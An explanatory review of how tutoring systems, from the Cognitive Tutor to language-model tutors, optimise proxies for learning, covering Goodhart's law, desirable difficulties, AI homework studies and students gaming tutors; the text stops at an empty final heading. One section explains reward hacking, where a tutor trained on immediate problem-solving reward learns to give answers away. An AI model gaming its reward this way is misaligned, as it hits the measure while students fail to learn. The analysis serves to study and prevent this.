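# Proxy Objectives in AI Tutors: What Decades of Tutoring Research Show About Optimising for Learning

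## What a tutoring system is told to maximise

A tutoring system is a computer program that teaches one student at a time. It sets a problem, responds to what the student types, and chooses the next problem. Schools and universities use these programs mostly for mathematics, science and programming, usually alongside a human teacher. Researchers have been building them since the early 1960s.

A tutoring system is meant to produce learning, a lasting change in what a student can do without help, but no program can observe that change directly. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* distinguishes learning events, which happen in the student's mind and can't be observed, from steps, which the student takes on screen and the computer can record. In one of his examples, a student has reduced an equation to 2.3x = 42.45 and then types x = 18.46. That is a single step, but it involves three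 pieces of reasoning (setting up the division, carrying it out and rounding the result). The computer receives only the typed line and has to infer the reasoning, and it can infer wrongly because the student may have copied the answer from a classmate. So the people who build a tutor have to choose something the computer can count and design the software to increase it.

### Two kinds of tutor

Most of the older evidence comes from step-by-step tutors, especially the Cognitive Tutor, which began at Carnegie Mellon University and is used for mathematics in many American schools. VanLehn describes these tutors as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and selects the next one, while the inner loop runs once per step and gives feedback and hints. The algebra version of the Cognitive Tutor marks each entry right or wrong immediately, gives a hint whenever the student asks, and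 gives one automatically after two wrong steps in a row.

To judge a step, the program must be able to solve the problem itself. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) describe how they built such programs, starting in 1983 with one tutor for the programming language LISP and another for geometry proofs. They wrote out the skill as a large set of if-then rules. One geometry rule is, roughly, "if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, set the subgoal of proving that their corresponding parts are congruent." The program runs the rules to generate acceptable next moves and compares the student's move with them. It accepts a move on an acceptable path without comment and responds to a familiar mistake with a message about it. Early trials usually, though not always, found significant gains. In the best cases, students became at least as proficient as conventionally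 taught students in a third of the time.

Two parts of the design, the hints and the mastery estimate, matter for what students later did with it. If a student keeps asking for hints, the last one (the "bottom-out" hint) gives the answer. Koedinger and Aleven explain in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* that every step should end with the student having seen a correct response, and that the program will return to the same skill later so that the student has to show it unassisted. The mastery estimate is the software's computed probability that a student has learned a skill. The program keeps setting problems until this estimate is high enough for every skill in the unit.

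A language-model tutor instead teaches through conversation, using a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. The student can type anything, and nobody has to write out the rules of the subject beforehand. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy offers with its online exercises, is a current example. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report their two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with the tutor configured to coach students and withhold answers.

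That configuration conflicts with the training of the underlying models, which developers mostly optimise for general helpfulness. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) points out that a generally helpful model often reveals the solution too early or fails to work out what the student has misunderstood. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that developers usually train tutoring models to solve problems and give correct answers, which is a different skill from leading someone else to those answers.

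The evidence on language models in schools is much newer than the evidence on step-by-step tutors. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers on AI in schooling up to age 18 and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. In those 20, students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. An update of the review by November, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), included 52 causal papers.

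### Teaching as a decision problem

The idea of calculating what to teach next is older than either kind of tutor. In 1960 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, published a book on Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices where each choice changes the situation in a way that depends partly on chance. The same year he published a two-page paper suggesting that a computer could adapt the order of instruction to each student.

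Howard's doctoral student Richard Smallwood had a working version by 1962. It connected an IBM mainframe at MIT to a microfilm reader and an electric typewriter, and taught 20 students a miniature geometry with six points in an average of 53 minutes. The program selected each passage based on the student's earlier answers and revised its predictions as more students used it. Smallwood left the educator to decide what made one choice better than another, but suggested measures such as the share of test questions a student got right after the instruction, the gain from before to after, or the gain divided by the time taken. These measures can rank passages differently, since a quick passage that teaches slightly less can produce more gain per minute than a slow one that teaches more. He also explicitly assumed that answering the test questions correctly was equivalent to understanding the concept.

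The general statement came ten years later from Richard Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford. Atkinson (1972), in *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, lists four things that someone has to specify before anyone can derive the best way to teach:

1. a model of the learning process;
2. the instructional actions open to the teacher;
3. the objectives of the instruction;
4. a scale of measurement that puts a cost on each action and a payoff on achieving the objectives.

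These line up closely with the parts of a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from data which choices pay off. Atkinson's model of learning supplies the *states* (what the student knows at a given moment) and the *transitions* (the probability that a given action moves the student from one state to another). His instructional actions are simply the *actions*: set this problem, show that example, give a hint. The objectives and the scale together make up the *reward*, the number that the designers want as large as possible. What comes out at the end is a *policy*, the rule by which the tutor chooses its next action from what it knows of the student. In symbols, if s is the student's state and a the tutor's action, the designers look for the policy that maximises the expected value of

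R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)

where R is the reward and H is the number of actions in the course. Since the true state is out of sight, a real tutor has to work from an estimate of it, which it computes from the student's answers.

Atkinson showed how much rides on the objective with a computer reading programme for first-graders. His model of learning was one equation per child. If child i spends time t at the computer during the year, the predicted score on a reading test at the end of it is

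P_i(t) = α_i − β_i · exp(−γ_i t)

Here α is the highest score the child can reach, α − β is the score with no computer time, and γ is the child's rate of progress. An hour at the terminal gave enough data to estimate all three. The school has a fixed amount of computer time, and each available action is a way of dividing it among the class.

He then computed the best division under four objectives, using estimates from a real class. Maximising the class average raised the predicted average 15% above that of an equal split, but it also raised the variance by roughly 15%, because the quick learners moved further ahead of the rest. Minimising the variance cut it by 12%, and maximising the number of children at grade level cut it by 10%, but both pushed the class average below that of the equal split. The last objective was to maximise the average without letting the spread grow wider than it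 would have been with no computers. Atkinson preferred this one, which produced an 8% higher average and 6% less variability. These were calculations, and no school had yet tried the resulting timetable. The children and the learning model were the same throughout, so the differences in which children got the computer came from the objective alone.

All four objectives also used a test score at the end of first grade, which is only a proxy for lifelong reading ability. Atkinson wrote that costs and returns are fairly easy to assign over the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term", because nobody can say with much precision what a reading skill will eventually be worth to a child or to society. In his vocabulary experiment, he looked as far ahead as was practical and aimed to maximise the number of words students could translate a week after the lesson.

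Researchers then did little work on calculated teaching policies from the mid-1970s until about 2000. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, traces another line of research to the early 1970s, when a few researchers set out to imitate human tutors with artificial intelligence. The Cognitive Tutor belongs to this tradition. The potential benefit looked large, because Benjamin Bloom estimated in 1984 that personal tutoring could raise achievement by as much as two standard deviations.

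Researchers usually report effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the SD. If scores on a test have an SD of 15 points and tutored students average 3 points more than the others, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, while Bloom's 2 SD would move the same student to about the 98th. The unit lets readers compare trials that used different tests, but the same 3-point difference counts as 0.3 SD in a group whose scores have an SD of only 10.

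Explicit rewards have returned with language models. Chang and colleagues, for example, train their tutor by reinforcement learning on a reward that combines a rating of the teaching with a check on correctness. Developers again have to write down Atkinson's third and fourth ingredients.

### Targets and proxies

The *target* is what the builders of a tutoring system want it to produce, which here is learning. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place, such as problems completed, minutes spent, a mastery estimate, or a rating of the tutor's teaching. An unaided test, which students take without the tutor or any other AI help, is also a proxy, but it is much closer to the target than most, particularly if it comes after a delay.

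Proxies have a well-known weakness. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities lean on it to control something. Goodhart's law, in the form people usually repeat, holds that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. (In that saying "target" means the number people aim at, in other words the proxy.)

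An invented example shows how this works in a tutor. A student is stuck on a problem, and the tutor can either show the answer or ask a guiding question. The made-up success rates are these:

| Tutor's action | Problem solved now | Similar problem solved on a later unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Show the answer | 95% | 30% |
| Ask a guiding question | 60% | 50% |

A tutoring system that optimises perfectly can choose different policies depending on its reward. If it earns one point for each problem the student solves now, showing the answer earns 0.95 points on average and asking the guiding question earns 0.60, so the best policy is always to show the answer. If it earns one point for each problem the student solves on the later test, showing the answer earns 0.30 and asking the question earns 0.50, so the best policy is to ask the question.

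Mixing the two rewards helps less than one might hope. If a share w of the reward depends on solving the problem now and the remainder on the later test, showing the answer wins whenever

0.95w + 0.30(1 − w) > 0.60w + 0.50(1 − w)

which works out at w greater than 4/11, or about 36%. A designer could put 60% of the weight on the later test and still get a tutor that hands out answers, because the two actions differ by 35 percentage points on the immediate measure and by only 20 on the delayed one.

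When training pushes a tutor towards showing answers in this way, the result is *reward hacking*, in which a trained system scores high on its reward without achieving the target. The term does not imply that the software intends this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, and here giving the answer away is rewarded more than teaching.

Goodhart's law covers only some of the ways a proxy can fail. In the example, the number of problems solved might have been a decent measure at first, because when every tutor asks guiding questions, the students who solve more problems probably know more. It becomes misleading when somebody selects tutors by it, since giving answers raises the number solved from 60 to 95 in every hundred while later success drops from 50 to 30. But a measure can also be wrong from the start, even if nobody optimises for it. In Atkinson's vocabulary experiment,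 accuracy during the lesson ranked three ways of choosing words in the reverse order of the test a week later, though none of the three aimed at accuracy during the lesson. A better measure would fix this second kind of error. It may not be enough to fix the first, because the better measure can fail in the same way once people or software start to pursue it.

It also matters who or what is pursuing the proxy. A student may want to finish the homework and click through to the bottom-out hint, which researchers call gaming the system. The software's policy pursues a proxy only in the sense that the designers, or a training process, selected it over other policies for its reward. A company that builds a tutor may track active users, and a school district that buys one may track minutes logged, partly because those figures arrive weekly and exam results arrive once a year. These proxies can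 conflict within one classroom, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged. For example, changing the software's reward does not stop a student from wanting to finish quickly, and an organisation may still judge a tutor by minutes logged even if students cannot game it.

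## Learning versus performance with help

A student has learned something only if they can still use it later and without help. A tutor can't check either condition during a lesson, because the lesson ends long before anyone can know whether the student will retain the material, and a correct answer given with the tutor's help is partly the tutor's work.

Psychologists distinguished learning from observable performance decades before the first computer tutor. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review the experiments in *Learning Versus Performance*. They use *performance* for the temporary ups and downs that can be measured during or straight after practice, and *learning* for the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) explain in *Mental Model of Human Learning* that retention means keeping a skill over weeks, months or years, and transfer means applying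 it in situations that differ from the training. For example, a student who can still solve 3x + 5 = 20 a month after the lesson has retained the skill, and one who recognises the same equation in a word problem about taxi fares has transferred it.

Learning does not always show in performance. In a classic 1930 experiment, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end of the maze until day 11. Before that, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got any food, but once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. They had been learning the maze all along, though their behaviour had not shown it. The opposite case, in which practice goes well but little of it lasts, is more troublesome for tutoring.

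### Practice that goes worse and teaches more

Some changes to practice lower students' scores at the time but raise them later. Robert Bjork calls them *desirable difficulties*. The best known are spacing practice out over time, mixing different kinds of problem, and having students test themselves instead of rereading.

Soderstrom and Bjork describe a spacing experiment in which high-school students studied French vocabulary for 30 minutes, either all in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more. Bjork and Bjork (2019), in *Forgetting as the friend of learning*, point out that after a longer delay students have forgotten more and do worse on a test, but learn more effectively if they study again.

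Researchers have tested mixed practice on mathematics problems of the kind a tutor sets. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught students to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. One group practised one solid at a time, and the other did the same problems in random order. The random-order group solved fewer problems during practice but did far better on a test a week later. In a later classroom experiment by Rohrer and two colleagues, described by The Learning Scientists in *Interleaving* (2021), students took a surprise test. They scored 72% on the kinds of problem they had practised mixed together and 38% on those they had practised one kind at a time. A larger randomised trial in 2020, with 787 students in 54 classes, also favoured mixed practice, by 0.83 SD according to Matuschak's notes.

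This is probably because students working through a page of similar problems know which method to use before they read each question. *The Effects of Spacing and Mixing Practice Problems*, a review of this research, concludes that mixing improves students' ability to match a problem with the right procedure, while spacing mainly helps them remember it. Self-testing also helps students remember. Students who reread a passage often recall slightly more of it after a few minutes than students who spent the same time trying to recall it, but less after a week.

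A tutoring system that ordered problems to maximise how many the student got right that day would therefore tend to group similar problems together, which is the worse order for the later test. Rewarding errors instead would also be a mistake, because a difficulty is only desirable if the student can overcome it, and a problem that nobody in the class can start teaches very little.

### An experiment with two AI tutors

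In spacing and mixing experiments, all the students work alone. A tutor adds help, which can raise performance much more than a convenient order of problems can. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) measured the effect of taking that help away.

The study involved nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic at the board, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, so they had a reason to want to score well on both.

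The researchers varied only the practice period, and each class stayed in one of three groups throughout:

- The control group had its textbook and notes.
- A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to tutor the student through the problem and to follow the student's requests carefully.
- A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers had supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students commonly make and how to respond to them. The instructions told the model to ask for the student's own work first, to give as small a hint as possible, and never to give the full solution.

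The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the effect that Bastani and colleagues estimated for each group.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same, with a margin of error running from a loss of around three points to a gain of around two. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* that he had expected better. Ranking the three groups by practice scores would have put the textbook group last, although it did at least as well as the others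 in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did harm because students copied its answers. Its arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, even though high-school students should catch bad arithmetic if they are reading the solution. Requests for the answer made up 31% of the first messages students sent to GPT Base. With GPT Tutor, by the fourth session, students most often began with their own attempt. The researchers also tested whether GPT Base had taught students wrong methods, since it was right only 51% of the time when they asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. If it had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT Base tended to get wrong, but the researchers found no sign of that.

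This is good evidence about copying, but the experiment can't show which of GPT Tutor's safeguards mattered, because the tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them. The exam also came right after practice, so it didn't test retention over weeks, and it tested little transfer. Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 on school mathematics, so students who copy from them should get higher practice scores without practising any more.

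### Homework and exams over 30 months

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers a much longer period, using 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The share of students using generative AI there rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. The students chose their own tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, rather than being assigned a tutor. For each student who started using AI, the researchers compared the change in results afterwards with the change over the same months among students who never started.

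After about six months, the AI users' homework scores were up 18% and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were down 20%. Losses on the high school and university entrance exams, which cover several years of material, built up more slowly, so a one-term trial would miss most of them. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were down 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the university one.

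In percentage terms, this loss is similar to the one in Turkey (22% in mathematics, against 17%), but the Chinese scores were less spread out, so the mathematics loss is 0.84 SD, about four times the Turkish figure. The average loss over all subjects is 1.4 SD. These are enormous effects for education research, and there are reasons for caution. The dates when students started using AI are self-reported. Teachers had told students to look up the registration dates in their AI tools first, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did. Students who were losing interest in school might also have turned to AI and started doing worse at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users and non-users had nearly identical results beforehand, and that only five non-users in the whole sample had a drop this large within six months. That makes it hard to explain the whole effect as coincidence.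 The entrance-exam estimates are weaker, because most students sit each of those exams only once.

Homework scores also stopped being a reliable guide to exam results. Better homework went with better exam results among students who didn't use AI, but with worse results among AI users whose homework scores were above average. A teacher who ranked these AI users by their homework would have put many of them in the wrong order.

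Most of the loss was among students who seemed to be having AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users. The AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long, and they had higher homework scores. These slower students may have had stricter parents or known better how to use the tools, so making everyone spend an hour on homework might not fix the problem. The time saved on homework was only 5 or 6% of total study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall. Strömberg and colleagues suspect that students were also outsourcing other schoolwork, and perhaps getting less out of their lessons.

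Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) reports a similar laboratory experiment with 572 students, which found no overall effect on an exam taken without AI.

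AI without safeguards therefore doesn't always harm learning. The tasks probably explain part of the difference in results. The Turkish students were practising methods that a teacher had just reviewed, so copying an answer meant skipping the practice. Contractor and Reyes's 210 undergraduates were learning about a topic for the first time, under supervision, so a chatbot's explanation could add to what they knew. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the task while keeping the students and the tool the same.

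### What students think they have learned

Students in the Turkish experiment could not tell whether their tutor was helping them learn. Those with GPT Base did worse in the exam than the control group but didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't.

People made this mistake well before chatbots. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues studied 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). For two class meetings, they split the students at random between two rooms. In one, students tried problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. In the other, they listened to a polished lecture with the same handouts and solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the second meeting, so every student experienced both.

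At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 said the active class felt disjointed compared with the lecture, and many described frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students took the effort of the active class as a sign that they weren't learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. Because the test came immediately after class, the experiment doesn't show how much students retained from either lesson.

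Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) review wider research in which people misjudge their own learning and so manage it badly. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compared existing university courses and found the Harvard pattern: 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in courses with little. In a randomised trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, students felt they had learned more in the active session. They already had degrees and a year of medical training, which may have made them better judges. Ratings are a particularly risky guide for a tutor of beginners, who are the least able to tell effort from failure.

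### Three difficult cases

Defining learning as what a student can do afterwards without help leaves the teaching method open. Giving as little help as possible would be bad teaching for some students. A beginner who doesn't know how to start a problem may learn more from reading a worked solution than from being stuck for twenty minutes. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who could see solutions written by ChatGPT gained 17% on mathematics problems, while those with no help gained 1.85%. The Harvard students also saw a full solution to every problem after they had tried it. A rule that a tutor must never reveal an answer is therefore another proxy, and developers who train tutors to avoid giving answers away still have to decide when a beginner should see one.

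Teachers also often give a lot of help at first and deliberately withdraw it. Suppose a student who can solve only 40% of problems alone gets 90% right in the first week with full hints, 75% in the second with a few, and 70% in the third with none. The teaching has worked well, because the student's unaided score has risen from 40% to 70%, but the weekly scores have fallen. A tutor rewarded for each week's score would have kept giving hints. Measuring learning therefore requires an unaided test before the lessons and another after the help has ended.

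The hardest case is a student who will always have the tool. Accountants aren't usually expected to work without a spreadsheet, and many of today's students will have a language model at work. For them, assisted performance can be the right goal. It can also be the right goal for a dyslexic student who uses text-to-speech in a history class, where the aim is to learn history. So it makes sense to read "without help" as "without help that will be missing when the person needs the skill, or that does what the person is meant to learn."

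That still leaves much to test. If the student and the tool together do no better than the tool alone, the student is adding nothing. Strömberg and colleagues found roughly this among the students who finished homework fastest, whose typical score was about what AI tools get alone on similar problems. Somebody also has to notice when the tool is wrong, and the Turkish students missed even arithmetic slips. Bastani and colleagues compare this with autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly when it failed. This argument gets weaker as the tools become more reliable, but another does not depend on errors. School subjects build on themselves, so a student who never learned to handle fractions will have trouble following an algebra lesson however good the software is.

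When the goal is assisted performance, it should be tested as carefully as unaided learning. An insurance company that trains staff to assess claims with an AI assistant should test them with the assistant switched on and include some claims that the assistant gets wrong.

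## Completion and students who game the system

Completed work, such as correct steps or finished problems, is the easiest thing for a tutoring system to count. Completion works as a proxy for learning as long as students think the problems through, but some students finish them without doing so. Ryan Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of this habit to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype. A high-school student later called it "sleazing". Researchers now call it *gaming the system*, the winning entry in a contest Baker held when he began studying it at Carnegie Mellon.

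### How to finish a problem without solving it

Students can game ASSISTments, an online homework system for mathematics, with little effort. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which students can submit as many answers as they like but can't move on until one is correct. Each problem has three hints, and the last one gives the answer, like the bottom-out hint in the Cognitive Tutor.

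A student who only wants to finish can click through the hints and copy the answer, which researchers call help abuse or hint abuse. The student can also guess systematically, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 or ticking one checkbox after another until the software accepts an answer. Either way, the software moves on because it requires only a correct entry. Completed problems look the same on a report whether or not the student solved them. Gamed answers can also make the software overestimate what a student knows, an effect that *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) simulates.

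*Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) defines gaming as trying to succeed "by exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material". Gaming differs from cheating in that it breaks no rule. Students use buttons the designers gave them, but not for their intended purpose. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) compares gaming to guessing strategies for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Companies openly teach students to use the structure of SAT questions to guess better, and most people accept this, though they don't accept cheating on the test.

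Gaming also differs from being off task. A student who is chatting or staring out of the window has stopped working on the lesson, while a gaming student is busy at the keyboard and may be completing problems faster than anyone else. The 2004 paper treated gaming as a kind of off-task behaviour, but Baker later dropped that idea and says he has regretted the title ever since.

Gaming is harder to separate from honest help-seeking, because the clicks can be identical. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) draws on an older distinction between *instrumental* help-seeking, in which students ask for just enough help to get past an obstacle, and *executive* help-seeking, in which they try to have someone else do the task. A student who has no idea how to start should ask for help straight away, and a student who clicks through to the last hint may then study it as a worked example.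 Software that looks for gaming therefore relies heavily on timing. Vanacore and colleagues counted nine seconds or more per hint as reading, and three seconds or less as searching for the answer. That is a reasonable guess, but a student can look at a hint for nine seconds without reading it.

### What observers saw in five classrooms

In 2000, two Carnegie Mellon researchers linked help abuse to poorer learning. In their 2004 study, Baker and colleagues compared gaming with the other ways students avoid work. They followed 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, in five classes at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States. The students spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about drawing scatterplots, with a short test before and after.

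During the lesson, observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand so that they wouldn't just watch whatever looked most interesting. They watched out of the corner of an eye while appearing to look at somebody else. They made 563 observations, about eight per student, and sorted each into one of six categories. Students were working on the tutor or talking about the subject in 82% of the observations. The table shows the other four categories. A correlation of −1 would mean that post-test scores fell in an exact straight line as the behaviour became more frequent, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

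| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with post-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary off-task behaviour | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Gaming was the only one of the four behaviours with a statistically significant correlation with post-test scores. It predicted them about as well as pre-test scores did (0.32), and the correlation was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and general achievement in the course. If students learned less only because they lost working time, chatting should have mattered more, since it took up almost four times as much of the lesson.

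The eight students whom Baker and colleagues saw gaming more than 10% of the time averaged 44% on the post-test, against 78% for the 53 who never gamed. But they had also known much less at the start, averaging 8% on the pre-test against 49%. A fairer comparison is with the 24 students who never gamed but had similarly low pre-test scores. Those students went from 7% to 68%, finishing 24 points above the students who gamed. With only eight students in one group, this difference had a p-value of 0.10, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

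A correlational study of this size can show that students who gamed the system tended to learn less, and that their pre-test scores don't fully explain the difference. Its estimate of the strength of that relationship is imprecise, since with 70 students the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.38 runs from about −0.16 to −0.56. The eight observations of each student also add up to less than three minutes, so a single observation of gaming could be enough to put a student in the high-gaming group.

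The study also cannot show that gaming caused the lower scores. The pre-test was so hard for the weakest students that it could hardly distinguish between them, and students who found the lesson most confusing might have gamed more and also learned less for reasons other than gaming. Students who gamed more also talked more to teachers and classmates about the subject (correlation of 0.37). They may have been collecting answers from people too, or teachers may have come over because they saw the students gaming.

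Later studies are much larger but have some of the same problems. In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming* (2025), Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues used a year of records from 3,361 middle-school students in Massachusetts. The researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia, the current version of the Cognitive Tutor. Among students with the same predicted reading ability, those who gamed one SD more scored 0.37 SD lower on the state mathematics test. The comparison didn't account for how good the students already were at mathematics, so part of this gap may have existed before the year began.

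ASSISTments had been predicting lower state test scores than its students actually got. In *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger (2005) suspected that gaming was making some students look weaker than they were. None of their nine measures, such as how often a student went straight to the last hint, explained a significant part of the error, but they had only 68 students, who had used the system for an average of 40 minutes each.

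### Harmful and harmless gaming

Baker's group trained software to recognise gaming from records of students' clicks. The software distinguished students who gamed but still learned the material from those who gamed and did not learn it, two groups that had looked identical to classroom observers. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) applied this distinction to 102 students. Those who did more of the harmful kind of gaming had lower post-test scores, with a correlation of −0.33 after allowing for the pre-test, while the other kind had no significant relationship with learning.

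Whether gaming harms learning seems to depend on which steps students skip. Harmful gaming tends to happen on the hardest steps, where students have most to learn, while a student who rushes through a step they can already do loses very little. The evidence is partly circular, however, because the software was trained to recognise harmful gaming from students' test scores as well as from classroom observations. Its classifications were therefore likely to correlate with test scores.

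### Why students game

The most popular early explanation was that students game the system because they have *performance goals*, meaning that they want to do well, or appear to, more than they want to learn. Two research groups had predicted this, and half of the 18 teachers surveyed in Baker and colleagues' 2008 article put it among their top three reasons for gaming.

Students' own answers did not support the idea that performance goals lead to gaming. In the 2005 study, students who preferred problems they could get right to problems they would learn from gamed no more than other students. They worked about half a second more slowly per step and made fewer errors, which is consistent with wanting to look good, since guessing leads to many errors. Among 323 ASSISTments users in the 2008 article, answers to four of five questions about performance goals were not significantly related to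 gaming, and answers to the fifth had a correlation of only 0.10.

Disliking mathematics was a better explanation for gaming. ASSISTments users gamed less if they liked their mathematics class (−0.21) or thought they were good at the subject (−0.26), and more if they had found many of the problems frustratingly hard (0.23). In a separate group of Cognitive Tutor users, students who said they try to finish whatever they begin also gamed less (−0.26). Twelve of the 18 teachers had named frustration, but only four had named dislike of mathematics. Anxiety, another popular guess, was unrelated to gaming in the one group of students asked about it.

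These correlations are all small. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in how much students game, and the questionnaires reveal little about what students are thinking at the time. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had ten university students talk aloud as they worked with a chemistry tutor. The students often said more while gaming than at other times. They were more likely to be taking in information or noticing a mistake, and less likely to be planning what to do next. So they still seem to have been thinking while gaming, but in reaction to one error after another.

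The chemistry study can only be suggestive, because it had ten volunteers and a researcher was listening. Baker gives a reason to be wary of studying gaming outside classrooms. A colleague told him that students who gamed in her laboratory stopped when she asked them to, but he writes that a student in a classroom typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away.

### The student or the lesson?

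The design of the lessons may matter more than students' attitudes. In 2009 Baker and other colleagues compared 22 Cognitive Tutor algebra lessons on 79 features. According to Zhang and colleagues, features of the software accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student traits such as interest in mathematics. For example, students gamed more in lessons with unclear toolbar icons or with hints about abstract principles.

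Two years later, Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*, came to the opposite conclusion. Using records from six college physics classes, they found that knowing which student was working predicted gaming better than knowing which problem the student was working on. This surprised them, so they repeated the analysis on high-school students using the algebra Cognitive Tutor and got the same result.

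Both findings can be right, because the studies compared different things. The 2009 study examined why some lessons attract more gaming than others, and compared lesson features with the handful of student attitudes measured by questionnaires. Muldner and colleagues used the student's identity, which covers everything stable about a person, including prior knowledge and habits that the questionnaires hadn't measured. They also compared students with single problems, whereas a confusing toolbar affects every problem in a lesson. The 56% may also be too high, because with 79 features and only 22 lessons, some features would match the gaming rates by chance.

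The 2009 study also wrongly reported that students gamed more in lessons without problem scenarios, the short stories that surround a word problem. Among lessons that had text, those with less of it tended to have more gaming. But students gamed less in lessons without scenarios than the amount of text would predict, as Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues explain in *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"*.

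Gaming can depend on both the student and the lesson. In the Massachusetts records, Khanna and colleagues found that students gamed 19% of the time in lessons with a lot of reading and 15% in lessons without, and that weaker readers gamed more overall. ASSISTments students were also more likely to game when they had to tick all the answers that applied than when they had to type a number, probably because checkboxes are easier to guess.

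### Making gaming harder

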